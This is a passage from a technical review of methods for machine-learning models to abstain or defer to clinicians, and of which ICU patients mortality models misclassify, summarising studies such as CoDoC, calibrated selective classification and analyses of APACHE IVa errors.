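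The researchers tested this on insurance records, predicting whether a patient had any of the chronic illnesses in a standard index. Doctors' real decisions were hard to obtain, so a second neural network stood in for the doctor. This network also received the patient's main diagnosis and was wrong 16% of the time, compared with 21% for the basic model. In one experiment the researchers reversed 30% of its answers about men, which would raise a 16% error rate to about 36%. The trained rule then deferred more women and fewer men, and this shift was clearer than with ordinary abstention.

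Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, start by counting the team's errors. The rule that minimizes this count is to defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely outcome. The count is difficult to train on because each case adds either 0 or 1, which gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. They replace it with a surrogate, a smooth loss that has the same best solution.

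Their network has an output for each outcome and one more for "defer". The outputs are positive shares that add up to 1, and the loss for each past case is

−log(share of the true outcome) − k × log(share of "defer")

where k is 1 if the expert judged that case correctly and 0 if not. A case the expert got wrong raises only the share of the true outcome. A case the expert got right raises the "defer" share as well.

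With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, each outcome's share is its probability divided by 1 + q, where q is the expert's chance of being right, and the "defer" share is q/(1 + q). If a patient has a 70% chance of survival and q is 80%, the shares are 0.39 for survival, 0.17 for death and 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers. If q is 60% for the same patient, the shares are 0.44 for survival, 0.19 for death and 0.38 for "defer", so the system predicts survival.

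A developer could also train the predictor on its own, train a second model to predict the expert's errors, and compare the two confidences. In theory this leads to the same rule, but in practice the predictor uses part of its limited capacity on cases the expert will handle anyway. With 2,000 training images of everyday objects and a simulated expert, joint training gave a team accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for separate training.

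Mozannar and Sontag repeated the comparison on chest X-rays. One simulated radiologist was always right if the image showed a support device, and right 70% of the time otherwise. Joint training raised the team's best AUROC by 0.016 to 0.043 over separate training, depending on the finding. Separate training did better than deferring on the model's confidence alone, but that advantage disappeared when the simulated radiologist was equally accurate on all images, as expected from the proof by Madras and colleagues.

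The surrogate's guarantee covers only networks flexible enough to represent any function. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposes a loss with a different guarantee. If a restricted family, such as linear models, contains a predictor and a deferral rule that together make no errors, minimizing this loss will find them, while minimizing earlier surrogates might not. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) develops losses with both guarantees. The second guarantee has limited value for a mortality model, since no predictor and doctor together will predict every death correctly.

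### CoDoC, a handover rule for a finished model

A hospital that buys a commercial model usually cannot retrain it, because regulators approve such models in a fixed form. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind for handing cases to clinicians without changing the model. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023.

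CoDoC learns from the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It does not need the images. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports that a few hundred cases are typically enough.

For each possible score, CoDoC estimates how much better or worse the clinicians did than the model on cases with about that score. The hospital chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms in this comparison. These estimates form an "advantage function", and the system defers at scores where the clinicians did better. Those scores often form a middle band, as in Chow's rule, but the clinicians' record determines its limits.

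Few past cases share any exact score, so CoDoC smooths the estimates. Without smoothing, many bands fit the past cases equally well, and some of them do badly on new patients. Smoothing helped in an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from. With the large British dataset, a plain search for the best thresholds gave nearly identical results.

The table gives sensitivity and then specificity, the share of healthy people whom the system correctly clears:

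| Task | CoDoC | Clinicians | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British mammograms, deferral to two readers and an arbiter | 68.3%, 96.9% | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
| American mammograms, deferral to one reader | 96.7%, 90.9% | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 3 | 89.2%, 67.7% | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 5 | 91.8%, 71.7% | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% |

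The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. CoDoC cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The main reported result is a 25% reduction in false positives compared with two readers, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth. In the American test, the ten-point gain in sensitivity over the model alone amounts to three women, because the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

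The tuberculosis results are the most useful for judging the method. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial products on X-rays from Dhaka, and it improved on the product alone for three of them. For the two strongest products, they then made the conditions as favorable to the rule as they could, letting it defer in up to ten separate bands of scores and training it on the test cases themselves, but it still gained almost nothing. The radiologists had little advantage over these products at any score level. A hospital could check whether its clinicians have such an advantage before it pays for a deferral system.

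CoDoC uses only the score, so it treats all patients with the same score alike and could not separate the two groups of 100 in the example above. Sometimes the score carries enough information anyway. In the British data, CoDoC was not given anyone's age, yet it deferred more of the women over 70, for whom the model had a worse false-alarm rate than the readers. All the results come from old records and depend on the assumption that clinicians would have given the same opinions if they had received only the deferred cases.

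### What an ICU would need to train such a rule

All of these methods need past cases with a clinician's judgment recorded alongside the outcome. Radiology departments routinely produce such pairs because someone has to report on every image. MIMIC and eICU contain measurements, treatments and deaths, but they do not routinely include a doctor's estimate of a patient's chance of survival.

A hospital would do better to ask its doctors for their risk estimates before the outcome is known than to infer those estimates from what the doctors did. An order not to resuscitate may reflect the patient's wishes as well as the doctor's pessimism, and a transfer to an ordinary ward may reflect free beds as well as optimism. The hospital would also need to ask about easy patients as well as hard ones, so that it can tell where doctors start to predict better than the model.

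Collecting estimates takes staff time, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on human labels for 5,000 images to predict when people err, then used it to fill in the missing labels for 50,000 more. The resulting team was right 96.3% of the time. A team trained by comparing confidences was right 95.1% of the time, no better than the simulated human alone at 95.2%.

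In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) trained one model to predict the errors of many experts from a small sample of each expert's decisions. With 100 labeled images per expert, the classifier and experts together reached about 89% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone. The ten experts were computer simulations, each always right on eight of the ten image classes and always wrong on the other two.

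When Ramgolam and colleagues made the experts perfect on only two classes, the team did worse than the classifier alone, by 0.9 to 3.6 points with their better methods and by about 12 points with the simpler ones. An ideal rule could never do worse, because it would stop deferring to an expert who was no help, but a rule learned from limited data may keep deferring. The method also depends on experts being consistently right or wrong about each type of case, and doctors estimating survival are unlikely to be that consistent.

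Timing also matters in the ICU, because a patient's measurements change by the hour. Waiting another hour may bring a decisive test result, but the patient may get worse in the meantime. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) point out that the usual deferral methods treat each moment separately and ignore later consequences. Their system models how the patient's condition is likely to develop and, at each step, compares the value of deferring now with that of deferring at the next step.

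### Clinicians whose accuracy changes

Learning-to-defer methods usually treat the clinician's error rate on a given type of case as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms with a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A rule trained on their average specificity would defer too few cases early in the morning and too many later on.

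Their remedy is to model the expert's accuracy as varying with time. One version trains a separate "defer" output for each part of the day, and another uses a network that tracks the expert's recent correct and incorrect decisions. They tested both on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. Average AUROC rose from 0.792 with an ordinary deferral rule to 0.837 and 0.836 with the two versions. A hospital would probably see a smaller gain, because the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

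Mou and colleagues also replayed the real answers of three people who had labeled everyday images, choosing people whose accuracy fell during the session. The second version improved the team's accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could be chance. Most of the benefit in these image tests came from knowing the usual pattern of fatigue. Withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points in simulation, which is encouraging for mortality prediction, where feedback on a doctor's estimate may take days. They warn that employers could use records of whether answers were correct to monitor staff, and that nobody has validated the method with real clinicians.

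The deferral rule can change how accurate people are. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three common deferral rules on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the rules deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the test images had the same 3% share, a radiologist would see 12 to 16 collapsed lungs in every 100 deferred images. That is far more than in ordinary work, but most of the deferred images would still be negative.

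One experiment tested how an uneven mix of cases affects people's accuracy by having 226 volunteers each sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Volunteers who saw equal numbers of both classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly. When 90% of the images were smooth, this fell to 62%. People did worse on whichever type was common, apparently because a long run of identical answers made them doubt themselves and wrongly switch. The volunteers were lay people who received no feedback, so doctors may react less strongly or differently. But if the effect carries over at all, a hospital cannot use clinicians' accuracy on their ordinary caseload in the team-error formula.

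Deferral can also make decisions less fair. Mozannar and Sontag had a classifier and a simulated human moderator look for abusive tweets. The classifier's false positive rate was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, and the moderator's was 0.03 higher. When a rule chose between them by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 0.449. A hospital would therefore have to check error rates by patient group for the model and doctors together, even if it had already checked each separately.

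### Using both judgments on the same patient

In standard learning to defer, the clinician receives only the case, while guided deferral also passes on the model's assessment. Researchers have built such systems for healthcare from open-source language models small enough to run on modest hardware, which helps hospitals that want to keep patient data in-house. Wrong guidance could mislead doctors, as the biased predictions did in Jabbour's experiment.

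A deeper objection is that choosing either the model or the clinician can waste the other's information. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove this with a small example in *To Ask or Not to Ask*. Two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four diagnoses is correct. The model has one fact and the doctor has the other, so each can narrow the diagnosis to two and is right half the time. A rule that picks one of them for each patient cannot be right more than half the time on average, however well it is trained, while anyone with both facts would always be right.

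Emergency doctors deciding whether to admit a patient with acute gastrointestinal bleeding consider the patient's use of blood-thinning drugs, which the standard nine-variable risk score leaves out. Pugnana and colleagues propose a system that asks the doctor for such information and feeds it into a second model, which makes the final prediction. To limit interruptions, the system asks only about the patients for whom the answer should reduce the expected error most, up to a quota the hospital sets. Training the second model requires the same kind of information for many past patients, and in ICU databases much of it exists only in free-text notes, if it was recorded at all.

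## The case for giving every patient a risk estimate

A model that abstains first turns each patient's risk into a prediction of death or survival, then withholds the predictions most likely to be wrong. Some medical statisticians would drop the first step. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) that a yes-or-no prediction mixes a forecast with a decision, and that the decision depends on how bad each kind of error would be, which differs between users. A doctor who is given a probability can make the decision and know the chance that it is wrong. If a patient has a 10% risk of disease and the doctor does not treat, the chance of error is 10%. At 40%, the doctor may order another test, but needs to know the risk to see that the test is worthwhile.

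Harrell accepts yes-or-no predictions for tasks in which the same input almost always has the same answer, such as reading printed letters, the task Chow studied in his 1950s work on abstention. But intensive care patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so a 40% risk may be the best answer any model could give. In a unit where 13% of patients die, a doctor can see from that estimate that the patient is about three times as likely to die as the average one. A 40% risk can also make the decision clear. If a missed death is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as 1, predicting survival for this patient has an expected harm of 4, while predicting death has one of 0.6.

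A model that reports only a high-risk or low-risk label can hide a substantial risk. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) found that a threshold of 31% gave the fewest misclassifications for ADNEX, an ovarian cancer model. A woman with a 30% risk would then be labelled low-risk, although 30 of every 100 such women have cancer. They put the harm of a needless operation at 5 and the benefit of treating a real cancer at 80, which makes the best threshold 5/(5 + 80), or 6%. Another patient may weigh the harm and benefit differently, and a displayed risk lets her apply her own threshold. Wynants and colleagues make an exception for emergencies, where staff have no time to deliberate and risk groups tied to set actions are more practical. This exception applies to some ICU decisions.

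### What a confidence threshold removes

If a hospital requires 80% confidence, its model abstains on every patient with a risk of death between 20% and 80%. Most ICU patients have a low risk, so most of the remaining predictions are of survival. The model gives no estimate for the patients whose need for a bed is in doubt or whose families are hardest to advise.

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, tested a model that uses chest scans to predict lung cancer within six years. When they kept only the most confident predictions, most of the patients who remained had a predicted risk near zero. A disproportionate number of the patients who did develop cancer, whom the model was meant to find, received no prediction. This made the error rate among the remaining patients look good. Fisch and colleagues argue that predictions for clear cases are also less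 useful to radiologists, but their experiments measured calibration, not how radiologists used the results.

A deferral gives a doctor some information about a patient's risk. In the CPMORS test, the deferred MIMIC-IV patients were about five times as likely to die as those the model predicted would survive. But a doctor who learns only that the model has deferred cannot tell whether the patient's risk is near the bottom or the top of the range for deferred patients.

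### Middling risks and unreliable risks

The argument for showing a 40% risk depends on the 40% being right. A confidence threshold makes a model abstain when the risk is near 50%, regardless of how much the estimate would change if developers retrained the model. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) derive a rule for unstable estimates, under which the model abstains when its expected regret exceeds a fixed threshold. Regret is the extra loss from using this model instead of the best possible one, built with full knowledge of how outcomes depend on the inputs.

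With squared error as the loss, the expected loss for a patient splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Here p is the risk according to each plausible version of the model, and p̄ is the average of those risks. The average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part, and the variance of p is the regret. The table applies this to the two hypothetical patients with an average risk of 30% from the comparison of confidence scores, and to a third whose risk is close to 50% in every run:

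| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of death in five runs | 28%, 31%, 30%, 29%, 32% | 5%, 60%, 20%, 50%, 15% | 49%, 51%, 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Expected loss | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.250 |
| Regret | 0.0002 | 0.045 | below 0.0001 |

A rule based on expected loss abstains on patient C first and treats A and B alike. With a penalty of 0.02 per abstention, Franc and Paplham's rule abstains only on B, so C gets a risk estimate of 50%, which is as well supported as A's 30%. Franc and Paplham illustrate the rule with a line fitted to ten simulated points, so its value for patients depends on how well the runs represent what the developers don't know.

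### Calibrated selective classification

Fisch and colleagues also take a middle position between abstaining on uncertain outcomes and never abstaining. Their model abstains on "uncertain uncertainties", meaning patients for whom the probability itself is unreliable. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. A prediction of "no cancer" would probably be correct, but knowing about the 30% might change the patient's care, so the model should display it if it can be trusted. The condition is

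E[Y | f(X) = α, g(X) = 1] = α

where Y is 1 if the patient develops cancer and 0 if not, f(X) is the predicted risk, and g(X) is 1 if the model displays it. In other words, the risks that the model displays must be well calibrated.

Abstaining on some patients can make the remaining risk estimates correct. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of death for each of 100 ICU patients. The prediction is right for 80 of them, but the other 20 are missing a liver test and their true risk is 40%, so 32 deaths are expected rather than 30. If the model abstains on those 20, the remaining estimates are correct. A confidence threshold can't separate them because all 100 predictions have the same confidence.

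Fisch and colleagues leave the risk model unchanged and train a small second network, the selector, to determine when to display the model's output. The selector uses the predicted risk and several measures of how unusual the scan is. Training penalizes it for accepting patients with similar predicted risks whose outcomes differ from those risks. To prepare it for new hospitals, the researchers repeatedly reweighted the 33 hospitals in the training data and could concentrate on the mixtures with the worst calibration. A threshold on the selector's output sets the coverage.

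*Calibrated Selective Classification* describes a selector that decides which predictions to accept. It was trained on 6,282 lung scans from an American screening trial and tested on 1,337 from Massachusetts General Hospital. The paper reports that the accepted predictions were better calibrated than those chosen by confidence or by unusualness alone. Across the lung scans and two collections of everyday images, the selector typically reduced one measure of calibration error by 18% to 25%. Some rules that simply rejected unusual cases made calibration worse than accepting every case. The selector also rejected relatively fewer of the patients who developed cancer than the confidence threshold did.

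Training still pushes the selector somewhat towards dropping middling risks, even when they are perfectly accurate. The training penalty is an upper limit on the calibration error, and it also includes the ordinary variation of outcomes around a correct risk. That variation, measured as the average squared gap between risk and outcome, is 0.25 for patients with a correct risk of 50% but only about 0.02 for those with a correct risk of 2%. Fisch and colleagues note that risks that are right on average can still be wrong for a subgroup, and that the method depends on the developers' ability to simulate the changes a new hospital will bring.

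*Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) trains a selector together with a simple correction to the predicted risks for the cases it keeps. In tests on medical diagnosis and images, this approach had lower calibration error than a wide range of methods that only selected cases or only corrected the risks.

### Showing an interval around the risk

A model can also display an unreliable risk estimate with a measure of how unreliable it is. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend that models come with this information. The CRASH model, which already provides it, predicts death or severe disability six months after a head injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a risk of 59% with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The risk is high throughout that range, so the interval supports using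 the estimate.

Riley and colleagues also trained two models to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one on 40,830 patients and the other on 500. To get an uncertainty interval for each patient's risk, they retrained each model on 10,000 random resamples of its data and took the middle 95% of the resulting predictions. The model trained on 500 patients gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Riley and colleagues consider intervals this wide too vague to guide decisions for some patients, and they accept that doctor and patient may then decide not to use the model. This is a different way of reaching abstention, because the people who will use the estimate decide whether it is good enough.

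Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. Riley and colleagues give the example of a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might see no reason for a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might want more tests because his risk could be as high as 10%. They do not recommend showing intervals to every patient, since a single risk is already hard to explain and a range may cause anxiety or reduce trust. *Highlighting uncertainty in clinical risk prediction* describes a calculator for emergency abdominal surgery, built on 127,134 operations, that shows a whole distribution for each patient's risk of death rather than just an interval.

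A narrow interval can give false reassurance, because retraining one type of model on resampled data doesn't vary the developers' other choices. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much those choices matter. They combined 33 ways of building an ovarian cancer model with 6 ways of handling the data and 3 source hospitals, and trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples. All 59,400 models estimated the risk for the same 100 patients.

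| Models trained on 10,000 patients each | Average 95% range of one patient's risk | Models that disagreed with the majority about surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the random sample varied | 4 percentage points | 1% |
| Sample, method, data handling and hospital varied | 39 percentage points | 11% |

For one patient, the range covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 100%. The average AUROC was 0.93 in both rows, so the usual performance figures did not reveal the problem. The large training samples were synthetic, and cancer was common among these patients, which tends to widen the ranges. But the pattern isn't limited to this disease. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* found that modelling choices could change whether 3.8 million people in England qualified for statins.

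This result is also a problem for the middle position, because a rule that detects unreliable risks from the spread between retrained copies of one model will miss most of the variation Barreñada and colleagues found. Part of the difficulty is that a patient has no single true risk to compare the estimates with. A predicted risk is the rate among people with similar values for a given model's inputs, so two well-calibrated models with different inputs can give the same patient different risks. Barreñada and colleagues still think a model is worth using if it improves decisions across all patients. They suggest abstaining at least when an estimate is only as precise as one from a sample of fewer than ten patients.

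### A risk that rose from 19% to 84% in half a day

ICU risks also change over time, and a doctor may learn more from the trend than from any one value. Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020), in *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, trained a neural network on MIMIC-III to update a patient's risk of death every hour from all charted events and test results. They describe a man over 90 on his second ICU stay. After one hour his predicted risk was 19.2%, against an average mortality of 13.2%. By the third hour it was over 50%, mainly because of low temperature and blood oxygen, and after 12 hours it was 83.6%. He died of heart failure 65 hours after admission.

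A model that required 80% confidence would have predicted survival at the first hour, when the risk of death was 19.2%. It would have abstained once the risk passed 20% and predicted death only when the risk passed 80%. The doctors would have received no numbers while the risk rose between those two thresholds, when a warning might have been most useful.

One patient who died can't show how often such a rise is a false alarm. Deasy and colleagues call their estimates calibrated, but they report performance as AUROC, which was 0.72 after six hours and 0.85 after 48. The network also gave weight to odd entries. In the man's thirteenth hour, when staff took only six readings, one of the most influential was that he had no known drug allergies. In other patients, resuscitation instructions and a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. A doctor may take a risk estimate based on such entries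 as independent confirmation, when it partly reflects what the staff already expected.

### When the displayed number is wrong

Supporters of abstention reply that a wrong number can mislead, as biased predictions did in Jabbour's experiment. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tested predictions of death in neurocritical care. In patients from outside the development data, nearly 70% of those the model classified as high risk survived to discharge. The paper warns that such predictions could make doctors pessimistic too early and must not trigger the withdrawal of treatment. Harrell would replace the label with the number, since "30% risk" is much less alarming than "high risk". But the model also somewhat overestimated the risk for patients in its highest range, so the number could still mislead.

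The dispute then depends on whether people can learn to correct for numbers that are systematically too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 lay people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched moving colored dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which color was most common and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and received immediate feedback. The colors were equally common, so only the stated confidence could help them judge.

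With an overconfident AI, participants judged 55% of the answers correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. They did equally well with an underconfident AI. When high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. People can apparently correct for a number that is consistently too high, but many struggle when higher confidence means lower accuracy.

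ICU doctors would have a harder task than the participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment, because they may wait days for an outcome, and a patient who survives a predicted 40% risk of death does not show that the estimate was wrong. The stated confidence in the experiment also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have reached 97%. But doctors can examine the patient, whereas the participants had no way to judge the answers for themselves.

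An AI's stated certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and slightly lower, between 5.5 and 5.7, when it was low. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people, who adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most sure. If doctors behave similarly, a displayed risk will most influence their decisions about the patients they find hardest to judge, whether or not it is right.

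## Which patients mortality models get wrong

Deferral can only help if the deferred cases include patients the model gets wrong. Studies of mortality models describe four kinds of hard case with different causes. The examples in the table assume a model that predicts death when the estimated risk is above 10%.

| Why the patient is hard | Hypothetical example | Can staff tell at the time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
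| The risk is near the threshold | The risk is 11%, and one slightly better blood result would have made it 9% | Yes, from the predicted risk |
| Measurements are missing | Nobody ordered a lactate test, and the result would have doubled the risk | Yes, but not whether the gap matters |
| The outcome contradicts the measurements | The risk is 2%, and the patient dies of an infection caught a week later | Usually not |
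| A value or diagnosis is rare in the training data | The body temperature is 31 °C, which the model has almost never encountered | Sometimes, by comparison with the training data |

One patient can be hard to predict for several of these reasons. Outcomes that contradict the measurements are a special problem because no one can recognize them until they happen, and some will occur even if every predicted risk is correct.

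### Right and wrong predictions in eICU

Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of correctly and incorrectly classified patients for in-hospital mortality prediction*, looked for features that distinguish misclassified patients from correctly classified ones. They trained three models on eICU patients, using nearly the same inputs as APACHE IV: a logistic regression and two models that each combine many decision trees. They included APACHE IV's own predictions as a fourth algorithm. They repeated the random split into training and test patients 100 times, so each patient was in the test set about 25 times. They considered a patient's prediction consistent if more than 90% of the results agreed.

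| Group | Patients | Share | On a ventilator at their worst breathing rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted to live, lived | 34,056 | 58.4% | 12% |
| Predicted to live, died | 546 | 0.9% | 17% |
| No consistent prediction | 13,108 | 22.5% | 36% |
| Predicted to die, lived | 6,572 | 11.3% | about 60% |
| Predicted to die, died | 3,984 | 6.8% | 69% |

Most of the consistent errors are false alarms. The algorithms were wrong about 62% of the patients they consistently predicted would die, but only 1.6% of those they consistently predicted would live. The choice of threshold explains much of this difference. Stenwig and colleagues chose the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. For a well-calibrated model, that threshold is the overall death rate, which here is about 10%. A patient with a 15% risk is therefore counted as predicted to die, although 85% of such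 patients live.

Wrongly classified patients resembled patients with the same prediction more than patients with the same outcome. No single feature separated right from wrong predictions. Patients who died unexpectedly were less ill, as measured by the physiology score in APACHE, than those who survived despite a prediction of death. *Potential and limitations of machine meta-learning (ensemble) methods for predicting COVID-19 mortality* reports a similar pattern in Brazilian hospitals. Patients there who died unexpectedly tended to have no other illnesses and higher oxygen levels at admission, while those wrongly predicted to die tended to be older and already need a lot of oxygen.

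Stenwig and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk with no information about a patient, 16% from age alone, 20% from ventilation alone and 30% from both. Age adds 6 percentage points if it comes before ventilation and 10 if it comes after, so its SHAP value is the average, 8 points. Ventilation's is 12, and together they account for the rise from 10% to 30%.

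Age was the most important input in all three trained models, and the top five inputs accounted for about 38% of the average prediction. But the importance of every input overlapped between right and wrong predictions, with no clear difference. This is not very surprising, because SHAP explains how a model arrived at its prediction. Two patients with identical records get identical SHAP values even if one lives and the other dies.

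### Risks near the threshold

Feng and Dubin (2021), in *Identifying early-measured variables associated with APACHE IVa providing incorrect in-hospital mortality predictions*, studied the errors of this established score in 89,322 eICU stays. They counted a predicted risk above 33% as a prediction of death, because the share of patients above that threshold matched the share who died. Of the patients predicted to die, 51.6% survived, and 5.7% of those predicted to live died. Because far more patients were predicted to live, that 5.7% made up about half of all deaths.

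On the study's scale, a prediction's distance from the threshold ranges from 0 (at the threshold) to 1 (a predicted risk of 0% or 100%). A risk of 30% scores 0.09 and a risk of 3% scores 0.91. Both error rates fell steadily as the distance grew.

Any reasonably calibrated model would produce this result. If the threshold is 33%, the model is wrong about roughly a third of the patients just below it, because they die, and about two thirds of those just above it, because they live. If the threshold is 10%, the model is wrong about nearly 90% of the patients just above it. The patients a model most often gets wrong can therefore have fairly low risks, and which patients these are changes when the hospital moves the threshold.

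Feng and Dubin then trained two more models to predict APACHE IVa's errors from data recorded in the first 24 hours. They used lasso regression, which drops inputs that add little to the prediction. Distance from the threshold was the strongest predictor of both false alarms and missed deaths. False alarms were also more common in patients with high oxygen saturation and low lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). Missed deaths were more common in patients with a fast heart rate and low albumin, a blood protein that often falls in severe illness.

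Among patients whom APACHE IVa predicts will live, every error is a death, so a model that predicts these errors is a second mortality model. It shows that patients with low albumin are at higher risk than APACHE IVa estimates. A developer could use that to correct the risk estimate instead of abstaining.

The error model also left many deaths undetected. Of every 10,000 patients predicted to live, 566 died. One version of the model flagged about 630 of the 10,000, including 153 of those who died. Another version, which filled in missing laboratory results differently, flagged about 2,250, including 373 of those who died. A hospital that deferred the flagged patients to clinicians would have them review about four to six patients for each one who would die, and the clinicians would still have to recognize that patient's risk.

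### Missing measurements

In Feng and Dubin's data, 39% of the possible laboratory results were missing on the first day, ranging from 3% for creatinine to 95% for amylase, a pancreatic enzyme. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability (2026)* notes that ICU staff measure lactate when they suspect sepsis or failing circulation, so a missing result often means that they suspected neither. Stenwig and colleagues likewise found fewer missing values among the patients predicted to die, probably because sicker patients get more tests. A rule that deferred every incomplete record would therefore send clinicians many of the less ill patients.

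A model can learn from which measurements are missing, but what it learns may not apply elsewhere. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction (2026)* found that the pattern of measurements improved predictions in MIMIC and eICU, but less consistently across settings than the patients' physiology did. If a unit starts testing everyone's lactate, a missing lactate result no longer means what it did in the training data.

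Whether a gap matters depends on the patient. Jin, Mazhude and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data*, propose a test called Feature Sufficiency Analysis:

1. Estimate the plausible values of the missing inputs from the patient's known data and from past patients, and draw 100 sets of them.
2. Run the risk model on each set, which gives 100 predicted risks.
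3. If all 100 are on the same side of the threshold, the known data are sufficient. If some are above it and some below, the missing inputs could change the prediction.

Jin and colleagues hid all the model's inputs and revealed them one by one, starting with the most important. They called a patient hard to predict if the prediction was still unsettled after half the inputs had been revealed. These patients clustered near the threshold, where a small change in any input can reverse the prediction.

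One test used 12 inputs to predict which heart surgery patients at a hospital in Maine would need a ventilator for more than 24 hours. The other used 35 inputs to predict death within ten years among outpatients from a 1971–1974 national survey, so it provides little evidence about intensive care.

| | Patients | AUROC | Accuracy | Errors (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prolonged ventilation, easy | 1,586 | 0.89 | 94% | 95 |
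| Prolonged ventilation, hard | 262 | 0.79 | 78% | 58 |
| Ten-year mortality, easy | 2,456 | 0.87 | 81% | 467 |
| Ten-year mortality, hard | 233 | 0.46 | 54% | 107 |

An AUROC of 0.46 is no better than guessing, but part of the drop comes from how the researchers chose the group. Patients whose risks are all close to the threshold are difficult to rank even when every predicted risk is correct. Some of the predicted risks must also have been too low, because the model predicted that patients with a risk below 69.6% would live, and 80% of the hard outpatients in that group died.

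The last column, calculated from the reported accuracies, matters more for deferral. Hard patients had higher error rates, but easy patients accounted for about 60% of the errors in the surgery cohort and 80% among the outpatients because there were many more of them. Jin and colleagues warn that a settled prediction can still be wrong. Their hard group overlapped little with the patients identified by a standard uncertainty measure.

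### Outcomes that contradict the measurements

Reviews of individual records help explain errors far from the threshold. In *Learning From Past Respiratory Infections to Predict COVID-19 Outcomes*, a reviewer read the charts of 17 patients who needed a ventilator although the model had predicted they would not. Six had scores close to the threshold. Another six had deteriorated within 24 hours, some within 12. One of the seven apparent false alarms was a correct prediction, because the patient had been on a ventilator but the structured record did not include it.

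Elia, Fisher and Mostert (2011), in *Case note and chart review of mortality in patients*, examined deaths at a London ICU among patients with a predicted risk of death below 20%, who accounted for 29 of the 155 deaths. In the 24 cases with available notes, they found data errors that may have lowered the predicted risk of two patients, and lapses in the care of four. Neither problem explains most of these deaths, and some deaths are expected among patients with risks of up to 20%.

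In sepsis, later events explain more of the unexpected deaths. *Clinical Trajectories and Causes of Death in Septic Patients* followed 352 patients with low APACHE II scores, of whom 89 died, more than the score predicted. The main cause of death was a later episode of sepsis, not the one present at admission. Average scores were similar, 12.5 for those who died and 11.5 for the survivors, but 34% of those who died had cancer, compared with 12% of the survivors. Unlike a later infection, cancer was on record from the start and could have raised their estimated risk.

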